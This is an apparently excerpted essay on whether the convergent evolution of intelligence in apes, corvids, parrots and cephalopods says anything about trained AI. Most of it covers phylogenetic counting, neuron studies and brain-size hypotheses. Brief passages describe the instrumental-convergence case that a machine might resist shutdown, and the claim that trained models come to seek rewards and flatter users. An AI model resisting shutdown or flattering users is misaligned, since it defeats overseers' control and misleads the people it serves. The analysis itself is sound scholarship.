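# Disanalogies between evolved animal brains and trained artificial networks

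## The argument from animal minds to artificial ones

Apes, crows, parrots and octopuses can all solve unfamiliar problems, although they are only distantly related and their brains look very different. Biologists mostly explain this by saying that complex cognition evolved more than once. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if evolution produced similar minds from several starting points, training large artificial networks may well produce similar minds too.

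A disanalogy is a difference that weakens an inference of this kind. Brains and artificial networks differ in many ways, but most of these differences don't weaken the argument. The ones that do concern whatever made the animals alike.

### Convergence and common descent

Two species can share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or because it evolved separately in each lineage (convergent evolution). Sharks are fish, and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land, yet they have much the same body shape. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023), by the AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, opens with this pair. It attributes the resemblance to convergent evolution, because both animals need to move fast without wasting energy and the physics of water favours one rough shape for that. The paper says that hoofed animals,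 by contrast, all inherited their hooves from one ancestor, so the number of hoofed species shows only that hooves do no great harm and is weak evidence that selection favours them.

To determine which history the trait had, a biologist has to place it on a family tree and work out which state came first, as Cartmill argued in *Convergent?* (2017).

The standard example for minds compares crows with apes. *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) reviewed experiments on corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. A New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a piece of wire into a hook and used it to reach a bucket of food inside a vertical tube. In another experiment, western scrub jays hid food either alone or in front of another jay, and later recovered it in private. Jays that had stolen from other birds moved their food to new places if another jay had watched them hide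 it, but jays that had never stolen did not.

Emery and Clayton inferred that the former thieves were using their own experience to foresee a theft. They concluded that corvids and apes share a "tool kit" of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking ahead). In their view, both acquired it because they had to find perishable food scattered in space and time and keep track of relationships in large social groups. The common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizardlike animal that lived 320 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

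### Neurons, artificial units and training

A neuron is a living cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branches called dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage near the cell body rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The pulse usually triggers the release of chemicals at synapses, the junctions where the axon meets other cells. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them.

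An artificial unit is a line of arithmetic. It multiplies each input x by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and b = 1, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs 1. The weights correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses. A large network has billions of weights, and what it can do depends on their values.

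Engineers do not choose those values by hand. They start from random weights, measure how wrong the network's output is, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. This is gradient descent. For a single weight w the step is

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the measured error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w rises, and η is a small step size. Nothing in the procedure has to survive or reproduce.

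Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a passage of text, mostly written by people, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. This is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In an earlier interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and also produces small internal procedures, such as the ones that let a model pick up a pattern from its current input.

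Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, trains the model by rewarding outcomes rather than by giving it examples to copy. Karpathy illustrates this with a maths problem that has a known answer. The model makes hundreds of attempts, and the trainers compare each result with the answer. Training makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed.

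### The premises

Set out in steps, the convergence argument runs:

1. Trait T arose independently in several lineages.
2. The best explanation is a selection pressure P, which acts under conditions C.
3. AI systems meet conditions C.
4. So expect T in AI systems.

A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary biology, though not settled. In *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, Seed, Emery and Clayton found that many explanations of great ape intelligence also fit corvids, but they called for further study. Most of the argument's problems begin at step 3, which extends it beyond biology.

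Kulveit and Hadshar describe convergence with three terms. The attractor state is the trait that lineages end up with, the basin of convergence is the range of starting points and conditions from which selection leads there, and the selection pressure is what drives lineages toward it. For sharks and dolphins, the attractor is their shared body shape, the basin is hunting fish in water in a certain way, and the pressure comes from hydrodynamics and the need for speed and efficiency. Kulveit and Hadshar add that a backbone also seems to be required, since invertebrates under the same conditions do not develop that shape. C therefore covers the organism's build as well as its surroundings, which makes step 3 harder to satisfy than it looks.

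Kulveit and Hadshar use a thought experiment to explain why they hope something carries over from animals to machines. Alien scientists have digital models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history, but know nothing of the physics. They could probably work out a decent amount of it from cases such as the shark and the dolphin. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that people who study AI are in much the same position, because nobody yet has the "physics" of intelligence, and traits that evolved repeatedly might reveal some of it.

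They try the idea on several traits, and these are not equally well supported:

- *Intelligence* is the best case. They list primates, corvids, cetaceans (whales and dolphins) and elephants. They concede that biologists have no agreed explanation, and offer one hypothesis: modelling a fixed environment soon stops repaying the cost of a bigger brain, but if the environment consists largely of other minds, each gain in one animal raises the demands on the rest.
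- *Agency* they take in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, in which a system is an agent to the extent that treating it as having goals helps to predict it. They call it "somewhat convergent" because it appears in many animals. By their own rule about hooves that is not enough, since they identify no separate origins. They also note that most animals are only weakly agentic, and guess that coherent pursuit of goals takes more information processing than it is usually worth. If so, the animal record may understate how agentic a system with cheaper computation could become.
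- *Sentience* they mark as highly speculative. They give no count of lineages and point instead to work that relates theories of consciousness to the design of learning machines.

Kulveit and Hadshar accept the objection that biology is very different from AI. They reply that evolution searched through control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as body shapes, and that a solution found repeatedly in very different species, or across biology, culture and technology, probably reflects a pressure that also applies to AI. This reply has some force, but evolution searched only algorithms "implementable by biological circuits", and the dispute is over whether that restriction shaped the results. Cultures and technologies are not fully independent cases either, since they come from human brains. Kulveit and Hadshar recognize the general danger and suggest that some properties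 AI safety researchers treat as convergent may not be convergent for advanced AI.

A bolder defence uses AI as part of the evidence. According to *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), brains and trained networks arrive at similar internal representations because both have to predict efficiently with finite resources. If the similarity were an accident of biology or a quirk of engineering, it would not have appeared in evolved brains and then repeatedly in engineered networks. This would supply step 3 directly, with efficient prediction as the shared condition. The argument leaves out the possibility that a network resembles a brain because it learned from material that brains produced.

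One can accept the biological findings without extending them to AI. The forum post *Birds and mammals independently evolved intelligence* takes the bird and mammal findings as evidence of strong pressures on animals, and even as a reason to expect intelligent aliens to be more like us. But it says there is no obvious reason to expect the same of AI, which does not face the pressures that all animals face. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also argues that human design and curated data put AI systems under different pressures from evolution's, but leaves open that they can be intelligent.

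### Three conclusions that need separating

The trait T can stand for very different things, and a disanalogy that ruins the argument for one may be irrelevant to another.

The most modest conclusion is that intelligence is possible with other designs. Corvid and parrot brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for chimpanzee brains, and lack a layered cortex. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) nonetheless puts these birds' cognitive abilities on a par with those of great apes. The conclusion requires very little from step 3, only that no single brain layout is essential. Because all the animal cases involve neurons, they cannot show by themselves that intelligence doesn't require neurons, but working AI systems now provide more direct evidence on that question than any bird could.

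A stronger conclusion is that artificial minds will be built like animal minds. The same review lists four features that evolved convergently in birds and mammals and may be "hard-to-replace": many neurons in the forebrain areas that combine information, a region comparable to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to those forebrain areas, and a way of holding items in working memory through changing neural activity. A machine could conceivably have functional counterparts of all four. But when the neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to make an intelligent brain, she limited the claim to vertebrates and called what lies beyond them "a wild west". The conclusion also depends on what "built like" means. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) describes as standard in comparative psychology,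 and then criticises, the view that very different brains can carry out the same cognitive processes. That view predicts similar abilities in distant lineages but gives no reason to expect similar parts.

Another conclusion drawn from animals is that artificial minds will also want to stay alive, gain power and rise in rank. Animals have such drives because the drives helped their ancestors reproduce. Animals that fled from predators, for example, left more descendants than those that did not. Trained networks have no such history. However, AI safety researchers have a separate argument for part of the same conclusion, which they call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that continues to exist and has resources, so a machine might resist shutdown merely because it cannot finish its task once it is off. This argument does not rest on animals, so showing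 that AI lacks an animal's evolved drives does not refute it.

### Karpathy's opposing case

Karpathy's short essay *The space of minds* (2025) argues the other side. He writes that the space of possible intelligences is large and that animals occupy a single point in it, or a small cluster, because one very specific kind of optimisation produced them all. Language models come from a different kind. He lists the differences, each of which raises a question that experiment or theory can examine.

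| Animals, according to Karpathy | Language models, according to Karpathy | What has to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue | Transformers, the network design behind most language models | Whether neurons do work that artificial units cannot, and which features of brains are due to limits on energy and space |
| An unknown learning algorithm | Gradient descent | Whether the processes that shape brains and networks favour the same solutions |
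| Survival and reproduction among allies and rivals | Imitation of human text, then rewards for solved tasks and for users' approval | Whether models reach animal-like solutions independently or copy them |
| An embodied self in a dangerous physical world | No body to keep alive | Which abilities fail to develop without a body |
| Continuous learning | A fresh start from fixed weights each time | Which abilities need weights that change during use |
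| Built-in fear, anger and disgust; drives for power and status | A pull towards guessing the task, collecting the reward and pleasing the user | Whether models act on anything like pain, fear or self-preservation |

Karpathy considers the difference in objective the most important because he thinks it determines where each kind of mind ends up in the long run. He says commercial pressure shapes language models far more than biological evolution does. Like Kulveit and Hadshar, he reasons from a pressure to the trait it should produce. He argues that models come to flatter users because companies select them by comparing how many people keep using them. He thus keeps much of the convergence argument but denies that AI meets the conditions that animals met.

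The essay presents no measurements and overstates at least one contrast. Karpathy says language models are uneven, sometimes failing even to count the letters in a word, because failure doesn't kill them, whereas an animal that fails at any task dies. But animals are uneven too. In the studies that Emery and Clayton review, Clark's nutcrackers could find their own hidden seeds up to six months later, but after one day they did no better than chance at finding food they had watched another bird hide. Pinyon jays, which are more social, could find food they had watched another bird hide after two days. Selection seems to have left each species poor at things it seldom needed, which is roughly what Karpathy says of models and their training tasks.

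He does accept some likenesses. In the interview with Patel he compared the transformer to a piece of cortical tissue, and said of AI and the brain's cognitive tricks that "we're going to converge on a similar architecture cognitively". He mainly objects to the expectation that AI will have animal drives, but he grants that models learn from what people have written and so remain partly rooted in animal intelligence. Human writing is full of fear, ambition and the wish to go on living, and a system that imitates it could acquire the corresponding behaviour without having faced the pressures that produced it in animals.

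## Family-tree comparisons: how many independent cases there are

The convergence argument depends on how many times a trait originated separately, which biologists count using a family tree. They mark which living species have the trait, work out which branches it probably appeared or disappeared on, and count those changes. Hoofed animals count as one origin, however many species there are.

### How the count depends on the trait

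Birds and mammals have large brains for their body size, while lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles do not. Mammals branched off from all the others first, and crocodiles are the closest living relatives of birds. Large brains could have evolved twice, once on the branch to mammals and once on the branch to birds. Or the common ancestor could have had a large brain that three reptile lines (lizards with snakes, turtles, and crocodiles) each lost. Two gains make a simpler history than three losses, so biologists prefer it unless other evidence supports the losses. Newer methods weigh many possible histories by their probability, but the reasoning is similar.

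Data from reptiles settle whether birds and mammals inherited a similarity or evolved it separately. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) point out in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* that comparing birds and mammals alone cannot answer this question.

The number of independent cases also depends on which trait is counted and how it is defined. Hair arose once, in the ancestors of mammals, but hairlessness arose at least nine times within mammals, according to *Complementary evolution of coding and noncoding sequence underlies mammalian hairlessness*. The paper lists ten living hairless species, from the naked mole-rat to the walrus, but counts nine origins because dolphins and orcas probably share a hairless ancestor. It uses a broad definition, under which a species is hairless if its skin shows through its hair. A stricter definition would lower the count by excluding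 species such as the pig.

Deciding whether a species has intelligence is harder than checking whether it has visible skin. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, in *Why birds are smart* (2024), conclude that all the bird species tested so far, including chickens and pigeons, use mental procedures much like those of mammals. Pigeons, for example, find it harder to tell two numbers apart when the numbers are close together, as monkeys do. But pigeons need more trials than crows or parrots to learn a task, and they apply less of what they learned to new material. If the trait being counted is the use of these procedures, crows and parrots may have inherited it from an early ancestor of birds. Most birds don't perform at the level of great apes, though, so if that is the trait, it seems to have evolved separately in crows and parrots.

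"General intelligence" may also not be a single trait. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the habit of treating the mammalian neocortex, the bird forebrain and the octopus's vertical lobes as general-purpose computers that differ mainly in capacity. If these structures differ in kind, it makes little sense to count crows and octopuses as two cases of the same trait evolving.

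Researchers can overcount how many times a trait evolved even when the trait is well defined. Different genes in the same set of species can have different family trees, and a trait that follows a gene tree unlike the species tree may look on the species tree as if it arose several times. Hibbins (2023) warns that standard methods then overestimate the number of changes.

### Four jumps in neuron number

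Biologists can at least measure neuron numbers. Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in 107 species of reptiles and 37 species of birds, then added published counts to reach 251 species of amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals). They also assembled brain and body sizes for almost 4,000 species. To count the cells, they ground each part of a brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei with a glowing dye, and counted those in small samples under a microscope. They distinguished neurons from other cells with an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons.

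On average, birds had about 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same weight would have, and mammals about 20 times as many. A 4.5-gram goldcrest has 164 million neurons, about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile. Most of the extra neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for helping control movement, though the forebrain also gained many.

To find out when this happened, Kverková and colleagues plotted neuron number against brain mass on logarithmic scales and fitted a line. They let the height and slope of the line jump on any branch of the family tree. A computer search tried different numbers and placements of jumps, with no locations specified in advance, and the researchers recorded the branches where jumps repeatedly appeared. They reported a jump only if its probability was above 0.7 and the group descending from that branch contained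 more than three species in the data.

The analysis found four major upward jumps in over 300 million years, at the origins of mammals, birds, core land birds (hawks, owls, falcons, songbirds, parrots and others) and anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes). A follow-up test showed that most birds and most mammals fit one line, well above the reptiles, while core land birds and anthropoid primates fit another, higher line.

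So anyone who cites this work as evidence of convergence has two cases of a first step and two of a further step, not four cases of the same step. The further step happened only in animals that had inherited the first. Kverková and colleagues take the small number of jumps as a sign of strong constraints on how brains can change. That may be right, but they also warn that wider sampling could reveal more jumps.

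The study could not have detected some jumps. Its rule about group size excludes a jump confined to elephants, because there are only three living elephant species. Large brains also evolved several times among sharks and their relatives and among bony fish, but at the time of the study researchers had counted brain neurons in only two fish species, both tiny, and two amphibians. Octopuses are not amniotes and were not part of the comparison.

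The four jumps in neuron number mark places where more intelligence may have become possible, but they are not origins of intelligence either. Several of the animals past a jump, such as marmosets and hawks, don't usually appear on lists of exceptionally intelligent animals. Neuron counts also differ widely between animals of similar ability. A chimpanzee has 7.4 billion neurons in its pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, while a raven has 1.2 billion and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion. Yet Güntürkün and colleagues judge ravens and parrots to be cognitively on a par with apes. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) argues that the link between neuron counts and cognitive performance is too noisy to infer a species' behaviour from its count.

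### The usual candidates and their shared ancestry

Those lists usually name apes, corvids, parrots, cetaceans, elephants and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). These six groups belong to three main branches of the family tree.

Apes, cetaceans and elephants are all placental mammals, so they share the layered cortex and the mammalian jump in neuron number. Corvids are songbirds, and songbirds and parrots are both core land birds, so crows and parrots inherited both of the jumps in neuron number in the bird line. The early placental mammal was presumably less intelligent than a chimpanzee or a dolphin, so apes and cetaceans evolved the rest of their intelligence separately. But they started with the same inherited brain features, which makes it less surprising that they ended up with similar abilities.

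The cephalopod line split from that of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago, according to *Time in mind* (2026), compared with roughly 320 million for birds and mammals. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) reports that some developmental biologists think cephalopods and vertebrates evolved central nervous systems separately, and gives some supporting evidence. If they are right, the common ancestor of a crow and an octopus had neurons but nothing we would call a brain.

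Cephalopods share a correspondingly narrower range of abilities with the other candidates. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which the same cue meant different things to a cuttlefish in different learning contexts. After a delay, the researchers presented identical cues, so the animal could choose correctly only by recalling where and under what conditions it had learned each rule. Cuttlefish are a good independent case for this kind of memory, alongside corvids and apes, but a much weaker one for anything that depends on long-term social relationships, since most cephalopods live short, largely solitary lives.

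Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 compared bird and mammal brains cell by cell, which made it clearer how far the two evolved separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, tracked how a three-neuron sensory relay forms in chicks, mice and geckos. The finished circuits work alike, but their neurons form in different embryonic regions and in a different order, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them separately. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that most excitatory neurons, which prompt other neurons to fire, have also diverged, while birds retain most of the inhibitory types, which hold other neurons back. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* found a similar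 pattern in the DNA that controls cell identity, though even the excitatory neurons kept some similarities.

### Many species, one event

In 2015 the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn called the mistake of counting related species as separate evidence phylogenetic pseudoreplication. They showed that widely used statistical tests also have this flaw.

Every mammal, for example, has hair and mammary glands, and no other animal has either. Each trait arose only once, in the ancestors of mammals, so there is only one coincidence to explain, even though counting each mammal species as a data point would give thousands of cases. Gardner and Organ (2021), in *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, found that a common test for linked evolution supports a link between the two traits, even though the test takes the family tree into account.

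Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why. Let T be the total length of all the branches in the tree, and t the length of the one branch on which both traits appeared. Suppose each trait appears exactly once, at a random point. If the traits have nothing to do with each other, the probability that both land on that branch is (t/T)². If one trait always brings the other with it, the probability is t/T. The test compares the two and gives a score

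D = 2 ln(t/T) − 2 ln((t/T)²) = 2 ln(T/t)

where a higher D means more support for a link. If the branch makes up 1% of the tree, D is about 9.2. Now add more species until the same branch makes up 0.1%. D rises to about 13.8, although nothing further has happened in evolution.

Uyeda and colleagues accept that it would be surprising if two blindly chosen traits both turned out to have arisen on the same branch and never disappeared. But biologists rarely choose blindly, and they often test traits because those traits define a well-known group. Writers who argue from animals to AI face a version of this problem. They list crows and apes because people already knew these animals were clever, and they tend not to mention lineages that lived under similar conditions but did not become clever.

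Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, reproduced the failure in simulated family trees of 100 living species. In each tree, two traits originated together once, so that one large group had both and every other species had neither. In all 100 trials the standard comparison preferred the model in which the traits were linked, with an average weight of about 93%. They attribute the failure to the set of models being compared rather than to the comparative method itself. The usual unlinked model assumes that a trait changes at the same rate all over the tree, so any group that is unusual for some unrelated reason looks like evidence of a link. When they added an unlinked model with varying rates, most of the false support disappeared.

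This repair keeps us from overstating the evidence, but it doesn't increase the number of independent origins. The two early jumps in neuron numbers, for instance, both occurred in lines that became warm-blooded, and Kverková and colleagues suggest that warm blood let animals support more neurons. That explanation is reasonable, but birds and mammals also both have insulated skin, and most of them feed their young. With only two origins, the tree fits explanations based on those traits about as well as it fits one based on warm blood.

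Gardner and Organ therefore advise researchers to design studies around the number of independent changes and to look for support from other fields, such as developmental biology. The 2025 brain papers provide such support by making it much more credible that birds and mammals are two independent cases, though they add no new lineages to the count.

### What correlated cases are worth

Treating two lineages as either independent or the same is too crude. Crows and parrots share much of their history and went separate ways for the rest. Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as several members of one household, have the same difficulty and a standard formula for it:

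n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they are copies of each other. The effective number of cases, n_eff, is the number of independent cases that would estimate an average as precisely as the n correlated cases do.

If ρ is 0.5 for the five amniote candidates (apes, cetaceans, elephants, corvids and parrots), they count as fewer than two independent cases: n_eff = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7.

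The 0.5 is an assumption. No one has measured ρ for the origins of intelligence, and it isn't obvious how anyone would, because evolution ran only once and there is no series of repeated outcomes to correlate. The answer moves a good deal with the value chosen:

| Assumed ρ | Worth of 5 lineages | Worth of 100 lineages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
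| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who thinks shared ancestry matters little can report three to five cases, while someone who thinks it matters a lot can report barely more than one. The formula does not settle which of them is right, but it shows that adding correlated lineages soon makes little difference, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred lineages of clever birds and mammals would count as about two independent cases.

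Using a single ρ for every pair is also unrealistic, since crows have far more in common with parrots than with octopuses. Suppose the five amniote lineages are correlated at 0.5 with each other and not at all with cephalopods. Adding a sixth amniote would raise the effective number of independent cases from 1.67 to 1.71, while adding cephalopods instead would raise it to 2.67. On these assumptions, amniotes alone could never bring it above 2, however many were added. Defenders of the convergence argument are therefore right to rely on cephalopods, even though there is less evidence about them.

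The right ρ also depends on the question. Birds and mammals are close to independent cases if we are asking whether intelligence needs a layered cortex, because they evolved different forebrains. For whether intelligence needs neurons, ρ is effectively 1 for the whole list, including octopuses.

### Whether birds and mammals count as one case

Separate ancestry doesn't guarantee separate causes. One objection is that intelligence is useful mainly where other intelligent animals compete for the same resources. As mammals became cleverer, birds living among them had to become cleverer too, and vice versa. Birds and mammals would then be part of a single arms race and should count as one case. Octopuses, which live in a largely separate ecosystem, would be a better candidate for a second. Kulveit and Hadshar's hypothesis that minds keep raising the demands on other minds strengthens this objection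 if it applies across species as well as within them.

The reply is that birds compete mostly with other birds. The scrub jays in Emery and Clayton's review were hiding their food from other jays. Lizards, snakes and frogs also live alongside mammals, and none of them became clever, so the presence of mammals can't be enough. Competition between close rivals seems a likelier source of most of the pressure, but it can't be the whole explanation either, because it is very common and large gains in intelligence are rare. Octopuses also aren't completely insulated from mammals, since seals and dolphins hunt them.

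On balance, the objection is a reason to assume a higher ρ, but hardly a ρ of 1. For birds and mammals to count as a single case, gains in one group would have to have caused the gains in the other, and their timing would have to match. Neuron counts from living species can't test this, because they only place a jump somewhere along a branch that may span tens of millions of years.

In an arms race, birds and mammals would have faced the same pressure but evolved separate circuits in response. They would still count as two cases for the claim that different brain layouts can support intelligence, but as closer to one case for the claim that environments regularly select for it.

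### A sample of animals

If biologists found fifty fully independent origins of intelligence, they would know fairly precisely what to expect of the fifty-first intelligent animal. The effective number of cases measures how far a small sample's average may differ from the average of its population. It has no bearing on whether something else belongs to that population, and AI systems do not belong to it. Every animal is made of living cells, has to eat, and descends from ancestors that reproduced, so studying more animals could not show what happens when those conditions are absent.

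Defenders can answer that a trait found in both crows and octopuses has held up across enormous differences in body, habitat and brain layout, so it is more likely to hold up across a further difference. This is reasonable as long as the further difference is of a similar kind. Finding a trait in octopuses is good evidence that it doesn't depend on having a backbone or a vertebrate forebrain, but it is no evidence about whether a system that natural selection never shaped would have the trait.

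Flight is a case where we know which evolved traits carried over to machines. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight independently, as Quanta Magazine notes, and all of them have wings and flap them. Wings and flapping are therefore equally convergent by the count of origins, but airliners have wings that don't flap. They need wings because, like bats, they have to get lift from the air. They don't need to flap because they are driven by engines rather than muscles. An engineer in 1800 could not have worked out from the count alone which of the two traits to copy.

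## Cross-species tests of what selected for intelligence

We know why wings carried over from birds to aircraft and flapping did not. To judge which features of animal minds will carry over to machines, we would have to know why evolution favoured intelligence. Biologists have several explanations, which they test mainly by comparing species. If a selection pressure favoured intelligence, species that face more of it should do better on cognitive tests, or at least have larger brains for their size.

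### Four explanations

According to the social brain hypothesis, the hardest problem many animals face is dealing with each other. An animal in a stable group has to keep track of who is allied with whom and who outranks whom. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five animals and 1,225 for fifty. So species with larger groups, or with more demanding relationships, should have larger brains.

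In ecological explanations, the difficulty of getting food selected for intelligence. Leaves are easy to find, but ripe fruit is scattered, lasts a short time and often has a tough skin, so fruit-eaters should have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Animals that range widely or have to extract their food from shells and crevices should also have larger brains.

Hardie and Cooney (2022) discuss a related idea in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, that seasonal or unpredictable environments favour flexible behaviour. If flexibility helps animals survive bad times, large brains should also go with long lives. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) report in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that they do in most mammals, birds and frogs, but not in reptiles.

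Van Schaik and colleagues emphasise parental care. A growing brain uses a lot of energy long before it can help the animal find food, so a young animal that had to feed itself could hardly get enough energy to grow a large one. Parents can supply that energy through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food. If so, brain size should rise with parental investment. This explanation is compatible with the others because it concerns which lineages could meet the energy needs of a large brain, rather than what the brain was for.

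### Group size and diet in primates

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the neocortex ratios of 38 primate genera. This ratio is the volume of the neocortex (the layered outer part of the mammalian brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. It rose with average group size but showed no relation to the share of fruit in the diet. This result became the main evidence for the social brain hypothesis.

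Later tests of the social brain hypothesis disagreed. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien recalls finding one study in which monogamous primates had the largest brains and another in which the largest brains were in species where several males and several females live together. Both results were presented as support for the hypothesis. This suggests that "social complexity" was too loose a term to test.

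In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) repeated the comparison with 144 species and controlled for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Neither group size nor mating system explained the remaining differences.

That did not settle the matter, partly because the method's results are sensitive to the data used. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis on two collections of field data. Both linked larger brains to larger home ranges, and neither gave much support to group size. But when the researchers restricted both collections to the same species and used identical brain measurements, so that only the field observations differed, diet was the significant predictor in one and home range in the other.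 Group size did appear in the best models when they limited the sample to the species in a 1981 set of brain measurements that Dunbar had used, so his result may partly reflect which species were in his sample.

The effects are also small. In the first collection, body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size, and adding five facts about how the animals live raised this to 80%.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, also criticised the usual statistics, but for assuming that a species adapts to a new way of life at once. They instead estimated how slowly brain size adapts, using 128 species, and found that diet and social life both affected its evolution. Their best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size.

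They also interpret the effect of diet differently from DeCasien. In their analysis, leaf-eating led to smaller brains, perhaps because digesting leaves takes energy that a brain could otherwise use. DeCasien suggests that finding fruit takes more intelligence. This difference matters for reasoning about AI because a machine might face a problem like finding fruit, but it has no gut competing with its brain for energy.

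In reply, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. They found that social measures consistently correlate with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to body size. On this view, some of the studies disagree because they measured different things. The primate pattern also need not hold in other animals. *Why big brains?* (2021) linked both ecology and social life to brain size in primates, but only ecology to brain size in carnivores.

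All these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, and it is a poor one. Lefebvre (2013) notes in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* that brain size accounts for only 13–18% of the variation among primates in measures such as tool use and innovation, after controlling for shared ancestry. A selection pressure could enlarge brains without improving problem-solving much, or the reverse.

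### Jays, parrots and parental care

Some researchers have avoided that difficulty by giving related species the same task. Bastos and Taylor (2020) review several such experiments in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*. Pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500, did better than western scrub jays, which live in small family groups, at transitive inference, which means working out that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. Pinyon jays also beat scrub jays and Clark's nutcrackers at reversal tasks, in which the experimenter switches which colour or location earns the reward. Among parrots, species whose groups keep splitting and merging did better than species that live in small, stable families at choosing which string to pull for food.

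These results fit the social brain hypothesis, and they concern ability rather than brain volume. But each study compares only a few species, which differ in more than their social lives. Diet seems to matter as well. Corvids that store food did better on a spatial task than corvids that don't, but the two groups did about equally well on a colour task. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviews tests of waiting for a better reward. The effect of social life is hard to isolate in these tests because most of the crows and parrots studied live in groups, which leaves few solitary species for comparison.

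Large samples of birds give the social brain hypothesis less support. Hardie and Cooney analysed 1,886 species and found that brain size depended strongly on how birds forage and how developed they are at hatching. Social bonds and territorial behaviour also had effects, but in the opposite direction to the hypothesis's predictions.

Griesser and colleagues tested the parental-care explanation on 1,176 bird species. Egg size, helplessness at hatching and the time parents spend feeding their young all strongly predicted adult brain size. Adding information about the adults' ecology and social life improved the prediction only slightly.

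Two of the same researchers have since helped extend the test to all vertebrates. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, first compared newborn size with adult brain size in 2,580 species. Larger newborns went with larger adult brains only in species whose parents did more than lay eggs and leave them. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, warmer bodies also went with larger brains, and warmth and newborn size each strengthened the other's effect. Song and colleagues point out that even birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains for their size than fishes with more complex ones. Differences in what animals need their brains for therefore can't explain the broadest pattern among vertebrates, although they may still explain narrower differences, such as why crows are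 more intelligent than ducks.

### A model of human brain growth

Comparisons like these show which traits go together, but rarely which one caused the other. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) built a mathematical model in which he could change the causes. The simulated individuals are all female. As each one grows, she divides her energy between her brain, her body and her ovarian follicles, which determine her fertility. She gets this energy by using skills stored in her brain on four kinds of challenge: foraging alone, foraging with a partner, competing against one rival, and competing as a pair against another pair.

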